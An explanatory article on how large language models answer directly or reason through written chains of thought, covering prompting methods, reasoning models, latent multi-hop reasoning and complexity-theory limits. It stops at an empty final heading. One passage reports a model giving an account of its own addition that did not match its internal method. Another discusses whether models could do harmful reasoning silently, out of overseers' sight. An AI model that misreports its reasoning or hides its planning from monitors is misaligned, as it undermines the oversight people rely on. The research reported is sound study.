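# Direct answering and chain-of-thought reasoning in large language models: how each works and how each fails

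## What is the difference between answering directly and reasoning step by step?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It can answer a question immediately, which is called direct answering, or first write out intermediate steps, such as the lines of a calculation, which are called a chain of thought (CoT). Until about 2024, users mostly got these steps by asking for them. Since then, developers have trained the leading models to write them without being asked, sometimes producing tens of thousands of words or pieces of words before a short answer. Writing out steps affects how often the answer is right and how much a reader can learn about how the model produced it. A mistake in an early step can also carry through to the final answer, which is a kind of failure that direct answering doesn't have.

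### Tokens, forward passes and sampling

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Text is not always split where a person would split it, and this can matter with numbers. Depending on the model, 276 may be one token or three. When Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) taught models to add in *Show Your Work*, they put a space between the digits ("2 9 + 5 7") so that each digit was its own token.

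The network runs once to produce each token. This run, called a forward pass, turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, passes these through a fixed stack of layers, and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stack is fixed, the network cannot use extra layers when the next token is hard to work out. Nye and colleagues suspected that this at least partly explained why models did badly at long calculations.

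The scores then become probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, sets how much chance enters the choice. Suppose "22" scores 4 and "21" scores 2. At $T=1$ the first is about 7 times as likely as the second, and at $T=0.5$ about 55 times. At $T=0$ the program simply takes the top token every time, which is greedy decoding. At any higher temperature it draws a token at random according to the probabilities (sampling), so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The early experiments on written steps mostly used greedy decoding. Users of the newest models often have no such choice: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests.

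The chosen token goes onto the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output $y$ after an input $x$ is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Every token the model writes becomes an input to the tokens that follow, whether or not it is correct. In ordinary generation, the model cannot delete what it has written. It can write "wait, that is wrong" and continue from there, but the wrong line stays in the text.

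### One problem, two ways

Suppose a shop has 23 boxes of 12 pens. It sells 100 pens and packs the rest in bags of 8. How many bags does it fill?

A direct answer is "22". If the model holds "22" as a single token, one forward pass has to settle the matter: the multiplication, the subtraction and the division all have to happen, in some form, between the end of the question and that token. The alternative is to write:

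> 23 × 12 = 276 pens.
> 276 − 100 = 176 pens left.
> 176 ÷ 8 = 22 bags.
> The answer is 22.

Some thirty tokens, and as many forward passes, now come before the final statement. Each line also asks for less. By the time the model reaches the subtraction, 276 is there in the text, and the network can take it from the page. (A wrong product would be there just as plainly.)

In symbols, let $x$ be the question and $a$ the answer. With direct answering, the model draws the answer straight from

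$$a \sim p(a \mid x)$$

With a chain of thought it first draws a chain $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, and then an answer from $p(a \mid x, r)$. The probability of ending at $a$ is then a sum over all the chains the model might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The left-hand side is written the same way in both equations but has different meanings. In the first it is the probability that $a$ comes immediately after the question, and in the second it is the probability that a run ends with $a$, whatever came in between. These probabilities can differ greatly in the same model.

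Suppose the model writes an error-free chain 80% of the time, and such chains end in "22" 99% of the time. The other 20% of chains contain a slip and end in "22" only 5% of the time. The sum then gives the chance of a right answer as $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.802$, nearly all of it from the error-free chains. Nobody computes this sum in practice because there are far too many possible chains. A single run draws one chain, and the user gets that chain's answer.

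### The prompts

Before developers built step-by-step reasoning into models, users got it through the prompt, which is the text they give the model to continue. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new question. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the examples give only the final answer. In one example, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer given is "The answer is 11." After a few such examples, a model answers the new question in the same way, without showing any steps.

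Wei and colleagues changed only the answers in the examples. The answer to the question about Roger now began with "Roger started with 5 balls.", worked out that the two cans hold 6, and ended with "5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." The model followed this pattern too. When asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, it answered 27 with the ordinary prompt. With the new prompt, it wrote a short calculation and gave the correct answer, 9. The researchers wrote eight such examples by hand and reused them for four of their five sets of math problems. This method, called few-shot CoT, involved no further training of the model.

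*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples are optional. The first prompt put the question after "Q:" and followed it with "A: Let's think step by step.", and the model continued with a chain. A second prompt joined the question, the chain and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model supplied the number. The sum over chains above describes this procedure almost literally, since the model samples $r$ from the first prompt and $a$ from the second. A small program took the first number in the reply, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. This method, called zero-shot CoT, raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%.

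The wording matters mostly because it affects whether the model is prompted to reason. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes, reprints the scores that Kojima's group got with other phrases in the same place. The score was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone, 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" and 17.7% with no phrase.

So examples and steps are separate choices, and a prompt can have either without the other. For the pens problem the four combinations look like this:

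| Prompt | Before the question | After the question | The model's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | nothing | "The answer is" | 22 |
| Few-shot, direct | solved examples with bare answers | "A:" | The answer is 22. |
| Few-shot CoT | solved examples with steps | "A:" | the three calculations, then 22 |
| Zero-shot CoT | nothing | "A: Let's think step by step." | the three calculations; a second prompt then asks for the number |

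The first two rows show direct answering, and the last two show prompted CoT. In both kinds of prompted CoT, the steps come before the answer by definition. A model can also answer first and explain afterwards, but the explanation then can't change the answer.

### From scratchpads to effort settings

The practice of letting a model write before it answers is slightly older than these prompts. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad", without changing the network's architecture. For 29 + 57, the training text spelled out the schoolbook method: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the sum is 86. For computer programs, the scratchpad listed each line as it ran and the value of every variable after that line ran.

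Writers disagree a little on how a scratchpad relates to a chain of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the scratchpad as the stronger device, a workspace where later steps reuse stored results, whereas a chain only mentions its intermediate values in passing. Hanada calls the basic idea the same. Hanada's view seems closer to the truth here, since both methods write earlier results as tokens that later forward passes can use. The larger practical difference is that scratchpads mostly needed training on a fixed format, while a chain of thought needed only a prompt.

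In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of its model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to improve the model's use of its own chain of thought. Users did not have to ask for the steps, and they saw only a summary of them that the model wrote.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe four months later. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which learned from a strikingly thin signal. A template told it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. Nothing scored the reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training algorithm compared the reward $r_i$ of each with the rest of its group:

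$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all use the tags properly, each correct response gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward does not depend on the chain, as Raschka (2026) stresses in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, but the update shifts the probability of the whole response, including the steps. The model's chains therefore changed a great deal without anyone grading them. They grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model's score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

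R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added training examples in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language, and accepted slightly lower performance as a result. Modern chains are readable at least partly because developers trained models to make them so.

Such models are called reasoning models. Raschka cautions that the name means only that the model writes an intermediate trace, not necessarily that it reasons as people do. Hanada shows the change on a single shopping problem, where the right price for an orange is $6. In February 2025, ChatGPT answered $5 when told to leave out its reasoning. When asked for an explanation, it wrote out the steps and got $6. DeepSeek-R1, given only the question, wrote a long chain that reached $6, rechecked the sums, and confirmed the result with algebra. These are single runs,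 so they only illustrate the three situations.

By 2026, users could influence how much a model writes through a reasoning effort setting. OpenAI's documentation lists values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though not every model accepts all of them, and gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels and explains that the setting is a signal, not a strict budget, so a model at a low level still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* also describes its levels as relative guidelines. "High" may therefore not produce the same amount of text on two different models, even when one is the other's successor.

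Responses now range from a bare answer to one preceded by a chain of reasoning as long as a short book. Direct answering is disappearing from the strongest models, which in effect have the instruction "Let's think step by step" built in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject "none" as a reasoning setting. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and in the company's tests a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. Smaller models keep the option, and developers can still turn reasoning off on Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort levels.

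To compare direct answering and CoT cleanly, researchers need a model that can do both, and some of the best current models can't. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from older, smaller or more adjustable systems.

### The tests

Most of that evidence consists of scores on a few standard sets of questions:

- GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, much like the pens problem, that take several steps each. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the best models did so well on it that it no longer told them apart.
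- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and many of them test knowledge more than calculation.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 tasks, such as working out dates or tracking objects as people swap them, on which earlier models scored below the average human rater.
- AIME is a competition exam for strong US high-school mathematicians, with 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers. It is the exam in the DeepSeek result above.
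- GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at a level that calls for graduate training.

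## How does a model answer without writing any steps, and where does that fail?

When a model answers without writing any steps, some of its answers come from associations memorized in training. Others depend on intermediate steps that the network computes in its layers but never writes down, which is known as latent reasoning. A single answer can draw on both. Researchers can now see this by looking inside a network while it answers, and their findings show that the common description of direct answering as pattern matching is about half right. In that description, the model produces whatever usually followed similar questions in its training text, so it could be right only about things it had more or less seen before.

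### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known demonstration is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas, so the researchers looked for something corresponding to Texas inside the network.

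This is hard to do directly because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of the first. It replaces neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers could then trace which features drove which others and draw a graph of how the model produced an output. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin".

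The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so the researchers tested its hypothesis by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. In the most convincing intervention, they found the California features using a matching prompt about Oakland, then activated them in place of the Texas features while the model processed the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

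Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps on the same prompt, which suggests that Haiku has memorized a direct link as well. Its answer about Dallas therefore seems to involve both reasoning and pattern matching.

A latent step also appeared in a medical case. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom to ask about. Haiku answered visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead.

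These cases show that latent reasoning happens, but they give little evidence of how often. The method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add two-digit numbers by adding the last digits, carrying if necessary, and then adding the tens. Haiku instead works along two paths at the same time. When asked for 36 + 59, it adds something near 36 to something near 60 on one path and gets something near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Haiku combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

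The last-digit path depends on features that work like entries in a memorized addition table, such as 6 + 9 = 15. "Pattern matching" is a fair name for that part, but the model also uses the same entries where nobody has asked for a sum, combining memorized pieces to get results that it need not have memorized. The "6 + 9" feature was active in a list of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

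The model can also keep an intermediate result for later use. When the prompt contains (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Because of the multiplication, they also activate other features that use the 9 to compute 27.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Their graph for this conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition and to do it in different ways. In their account, it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add as training adjusted the network until the results were correct, without requiring the explanation to match the method.

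### Why the second hop can come too late

Questions like the one about Dallas are two-hop questions. The first hop identifies a bridge entity (Texas), and the second uses it to find the answer. A model that answers directly has to complete both hops within a fixed number of layers, so it matters in which layers each hop happens.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two hops in six openly available models with 32 to 80 layers. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find out what a model had computed by a given layer, they used a technique called Patchscopes. They copied the list of numbers the model held for one word at that layer into an unrelated prompt, which led the model to describe what the numbers stood for. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the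 numbers encoded John Lennon.

John Lennon typically became readable in the early layers at the word "Imagine", and Yoko Ono some layers later at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity (John Lennon in this example) appeared at about layer 9 on average and the answer at about layer 13 or 14. When the model answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts separately, the bridge entity appeared at layer 12 on average.

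A few layers can matter because different layers do different work. After the network reaches "John Lennon", it still has to look up his spouse using only the remaining layers. If the information is available only in layers that have already run, the network can't retrieve it. Written steps avoid this problem because the network runs all its layers again for each new token.

The researchers tested this explanation by letting the network's early layers work with results from later ones. They ran a prompt once, copied the numbers from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer on a second run. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and on which word they patched.

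That is good evidence that lateness is part of the problem, but the percentages are best read as an upper limit, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any choice of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such choices. Also, the bridge entity appeared later on average in failed cases than in successful ones in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

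Researchers also dispute whether models generally go one hop at a time. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. For two-hop questions, they found roughly the same order as Biran's group. But for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity at about layer 6. This could not happen if the network always needed each result to compute the next. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall a broad set of related facts, which may already include the answer, and that later layers select one. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the order stayed the same after the researchers filtered out suspect readings.

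The two accounts may each fit some questions. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found both kinds of behavior in one small model, Llama 3 3B. When the model had to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite was visible in the middle layers before the Spanish word was. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the researchers found almost no trace of the director, even when the year was right. Across the tasks, whether a middle step was visible had little relation to whether the answer was correct. A correct answer to a two-hop question is therefore weak evidence that the model took two hops.

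### How far latent reasoning reaches now

Most of the models above are small or old by the standards of 2026, and latent reasoning has improved quickly since. One set of questions asks, for example, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-hop questions and 4% of the three-hop questions right. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%, which rose to 60% and 34% when meaningless filler text followed the question. On four hops, no model was much better than chance. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain because developers can't switch off that model's reasoning, so the tests had to use a workaround.

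Hops are hard mainly because each one needs the result of the one before. Adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76) requires two facts, but the network can look them up in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The addition is no harder, but the model then has to use the sum to look up the element, and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

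Much of the difficulty seems to be recalling stored facts at the right moment. Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt included tables with all the necessary facts and repeated them along with the question. This fits the account by Biran and colleagues, in which the second lookup fails because the remaining layers can't supply the fact.

Opus 4.5 can do a lot of mathematics without writing any steps. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from US middle-school contests, it got 45% right when it answered directly and 91% when it reasoned in writing first. Its no-CoT time horizon, the length of problem it gets right half the time when answering directly, was roughly three and a half minutes. Length here means the time a typical AIME qualifier would need, as estimated by Opus 4.5 itself. The prompt for this measurement repeated each problem five times,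 which helps somewhat.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extended the range again in September 2026. The table compares its results on some multi-hop questions with those of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were instructed to put the answer in the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Each lookup counts as one step in the second column.

| What the model had to name | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
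|---|---|---|---|
| The most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain in sake | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| The same physicist, with sake described as the national drink of the country with a red disc on its flag | 5 | 100% | 5% |
| The element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor honored by Belgrade's airport | 3 | 100% | 30% |
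| The same element, with Belgrade described as the capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same element, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same element, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| A message in an unusual letter cipher, given one solved example | many | 0% | 0% |

The number of steps is not all that matters, since Astra always answered the five-step question about the physicist but often failed the four-step one about the Danube. Familiar facts seem to be easier to chain than obscure ones. But an extra step can lower accuracy even when the fact is well known. Having to recall Einstein's birthplace cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%.

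These percentages should be treated with caution because they come from 20 to 50 runs each on a handful of questions, chosen from 24 for being especially instructive. The element questions can also be answered correctly by guessing. Most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves about seven plausible elements, so Astra's 20% on the hardest version is not far above what guessing could achieve, though guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the 100% scores.

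It is unclear why Astra is so much better. One suggestion is that it is a looped transformer, a network that passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. This would resemble built-in back-patching, since the early layers could supply a fact on a later pass, after the bridge entity had appeared. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general intelligence. Researchers can't simply repeat the test on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, because its reasoning can't be turned off.

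### Facts that a model can recall but not combine

In 2022, Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models often failed on a two-hop question even when they could answer each half. They called this the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it again on newer models, as a share of the questions whose parts the model can do:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with every hop right but the combined answer wrong}}{\text{questions with every hop right}}$$

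Suppose a model can name the author of each of 100 books and, when asked separately, give each author's birth year. If it gives the right year for only 60 books when asked in a single question when the book's author was born, the gap is 40%, even though it can give both facts needed for the other 40.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap shrank as models grew, from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the network) to 39% for one with 405 billion. It did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion, so making models larger seemed a slow way to close it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, compared with 18% for the company's reasoning model o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering.

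Models usually fail more often when a question has more hops. The counts in Liu and colleagues' data imply that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, failed on 56% of the two-hop questions whose parts it could answer, and on 81% of the four-hop ones. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 41% and 59%.

One possible cause is the training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a home town, a friend, an enemy and so on. A model might name a person's friend, and give the friend's birthday when asked about the friend by name, but fail to give it when the friend was described only as "the friend of" that person. Accuracy was 97% on single facts and about 1% on two-hop questions.

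The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people but not the others. For the people in that text, accuracy on two-hop questions that had not come up in the later question-and-answer training rose to as much as 76%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine versions of the experiment. Sentences that spelled out the middle step by naming the friend did not raise accuracy on their own, whereas sentences that skipped the friend raised it to 54%, or to 71% in a more structured format.

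This is the strongest support here for the pattern-matching view. The models seem to have learned associations about particular people rather than a general skill of combining facts. But the models were tiny, with fewer than a billion parameters, and the people appeared nowhere else in their training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that this isolation matters. Models failed to combine two facts they had just learned from added training, but could combine one such fact with one from their original training.

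Large models learn about Ulm, the Danube and Belgrade from a huge variety of text. Pairs of neighboring facts in the Astra questions must often have appeared together in that text, although the full chains almost certainly did not. Astra's results are therefore compatible with those of Karmim and colleagues, who leave open whether ordinary documents can have the same effect as their specially written sentences. Astra's results suggest that ordinary documents can, at large enough scale.

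The size of the gap also matters for safety. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* argues that a model that can't combine even two facts silently probably can't silently work through the much longer reasoning a seriously harmful plan would need. It would have to write that reasoning down, where somebody could read it. This argument is weaker now that one model can manage five hops, when earlier models struggled with two.

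### Common answers and common tasks

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well at all 25.

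GPT-4's accuracy on a shift cipher depends on how often that shift appears online. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on every other shift. A shift of 1 is the obvious first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and message boards traditionally use 13.

GPT-4 also did better on familiar versions of other tasks. It could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. When asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, it was correct 33% of the time. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which is equally difficult but has no common use, it was never correct.

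Accuracy also depends on how common the *answer* is. With one cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes could also be fluent. One message with a shift of 12 should have come out as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, and the fourth is correct. The model seems to have picked up a little of the message and filled in the rest with a plausible sentence, which makes the error harder to spot than gibberish.

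McCoy and colleagues predicted such effects from the way developers train these models. A model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text, where the likely continuation is usually the right one. When the model decodes a cipher, the right answer doesn't depend on how likely it sounds, but the model still tends to produce likely text.

The absolute scores from 2023 are out of date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show ...* (2024). The model scored 99.9% on the second-letter task and did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, though a difference returned when the researchers made some of them harder. The advantage for likely answers persisted more clearly. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% for the most likely messages and 47%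 for the least likely.

But o1 writes a chain of thought before it answers, so its scores on unfamiliar tasks apply to reasoning models, not to direct answering. The last row of the table gives some evidence about direct answering by a recent model. It covers a cipher in which each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them. For example, "oy" means T, because o is the 15th letter, y is the 25th, and T is the 20th. GPT-6 Astra failed every time. It may have failed because the cipher is rare or because decoding it takes many small calculations, and the result doesn't show which.

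### Right answers from surface cues

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Biran and colleagues checked for this when they prepared their questions. They first deleted the song from "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", leaving "The spouse of the performer is". Then they restored the song and deleted the relation, leaving "The spouse of Imagine is". Neither prompt makes much sense as a question about John Lennon, so a model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to either one was probably naming a famous spouse, or something it associated with the song.

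They removed every such question before studying the models. Depending on the model, this discarded about 8,000 to 11,700 of the 82,020 questions, or 10% to 14%. The model could answer these questions without the full information, but a simple accuracy score would have counted them as successful reasoning.

Deleting words does not catch every shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might find the year and then the host, but it might also answer "United States" because the actor's name often appears near the country's in training text, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. To rule out the first shortcut, they left out questions where the name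 and the answer might have appeared together in that text.

Newer models still have this problem, and they have been trained on more text that may contain the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known mathematics sets, including past AIME exams, without writing any steps. It did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. On the less familiar problems described earlier, where it scored 45%, it did worse as the problems got harder. When a model answers published questions directly, a high score may therefore reflect memory more than reasoning.

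The same lack of visible working makes mistakes hard to diagnose. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. A reader can't tell from that answer whether the multiplication or the addition went wrong, or whether the model did anything resembling either. The number doesn't look wrong, and a reader can only check it by redoing the calculation or getting the answer from another source. Asking the model how it got there may not help, as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows.

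## Why does writing out steps help?

Each written token starts a new forward pass that can build on earlier results, so writing out steps lets a model do more computation in sequence. Steps can also replace an unfamiliar question with several familiar ones. Both explanations have good evidence, mostly from different kinds of task. Most of the evidence also suggests that the words themselves matter, not only the extra computation.

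### Following the cups

Suppose cups A, B and C stand in a row, and someone swaps left with middle, middle with right, left with right, and then left with middle again. A model could write the order after each swap:

> Start: A B C
> Left and middle: B A C
> Middle and right: B C A
> Left and right: A C B
> Left and middle: C A B

Each line requires only the previous line and one swap, so the hundredth line is no harder than the first.

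A model that answers directly has to combine all the swaps before it writes anything. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. For example, doing the first two in the opposite order gives C A B instead of B C A. The network can combine swaps in parallel. One layer combines swaps 1 and 2 while also combining 3 and 4, and the next layer joins the two results. Four swaps then take two rounds, 128 take seven and 1,000 take about ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but as more swaps are added it eventually exceeds the network's fixed number of layers.

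Computer scientists use the name TC0 for the set of problems that a fixed number of rounds can solve. Formally, these are the problems that can be solved by a certain kind of circuit, built in layers from simple gates that each output true or false. A gate can check whether all, any or most of its inputs are true, however many inputs it has, or it can reverse a single input. For a problem whose input has length n, the number of gates can grow like n² or n³, for example, but not like 2ⁿ, and the number of layers must stay the same for every n. TC0 includes some problems that look laborious, such as multiplying two very long numbers.

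Earlier work had shown that a TC0 circuit can simulate one forward pass of a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, if the network stores its numbers with limited precision. A model that answers directly therefore can't solve any problem outside TC0 for inputs of every length.

A second class, NC1, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the number of rounds did when the network paired up the swaps. However, each gate reads only two inputs. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most experts believe that it contains more. Tracking swaps of five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if they are right, it is outside TC0. With three or four cups, there are shortcuts that need only a fixed number of rounds, so the example above shows the procedure but is not hard in this sense.

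### What a few layers can do with enough steps

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute any circuit of T gates if it writes roughly T tokens. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate, which the network produces by looking up the gate's two inputs and computing the result. Each written token then becomes input to the first layer, so the network can use all its layers again for the next gate.

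In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions with brackets and sets of linear equations. They used a simplified number system with finitely many numbers. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer that answers these problems directly would have to grow in size faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. If the transformer writes out steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, however long the problem is.

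The number of steps also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a fixed-depth transformer gains as its chain gets longer:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory (a class called L) |
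| About n | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states, including five cups |
| About n² | Also whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a class called P) |

For a question of 1,000 tokens, log n is only about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem where so few steps would help. Li and colleagues' proofs suggest why. If each step is one of two symbols, then log n steps allow only about n different chains, and a wide circuit can try all of them in parallel. By contrast, a transformer with no limit on chain length can simulate any computer program, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

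These theorems prove that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so a user can't predict from them the input length at which a particular model will start to fail.

### Which results are still conditional

The proofs that direct answering can't handle five cups or Feng's arithmetic assume that TC0 and NC1 are different, and would no longer hold if the two classes turned out to be equal. The claim that log n steps are too few for the problem of one-way links depends on a different assumption, that L is smaller than a class called NL.

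Assumptions like these need rechecking because AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in 2026. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes an OpenAI release in October that solved 372 open problems across mathematics. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Neither writer mentions a result on TC0 and NC1, and whether they are equal appears to be still open in early December 2026, as does whether L equals NL.

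One result by Li and colleagues needs no such assumption and applies to networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real models do. When such a network answers directly, it can compute only what AC0 circuits can. AC0 is TC0 without the gates that check for a majority, and its circuits can't even determine whether a long list contains an odd or an even number of ones. A transformer with the same precision can do this if it writes enough steps. So for at least one realistic kind of network, written steps provably extend what the model can compute.

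### Testing the depth explanation

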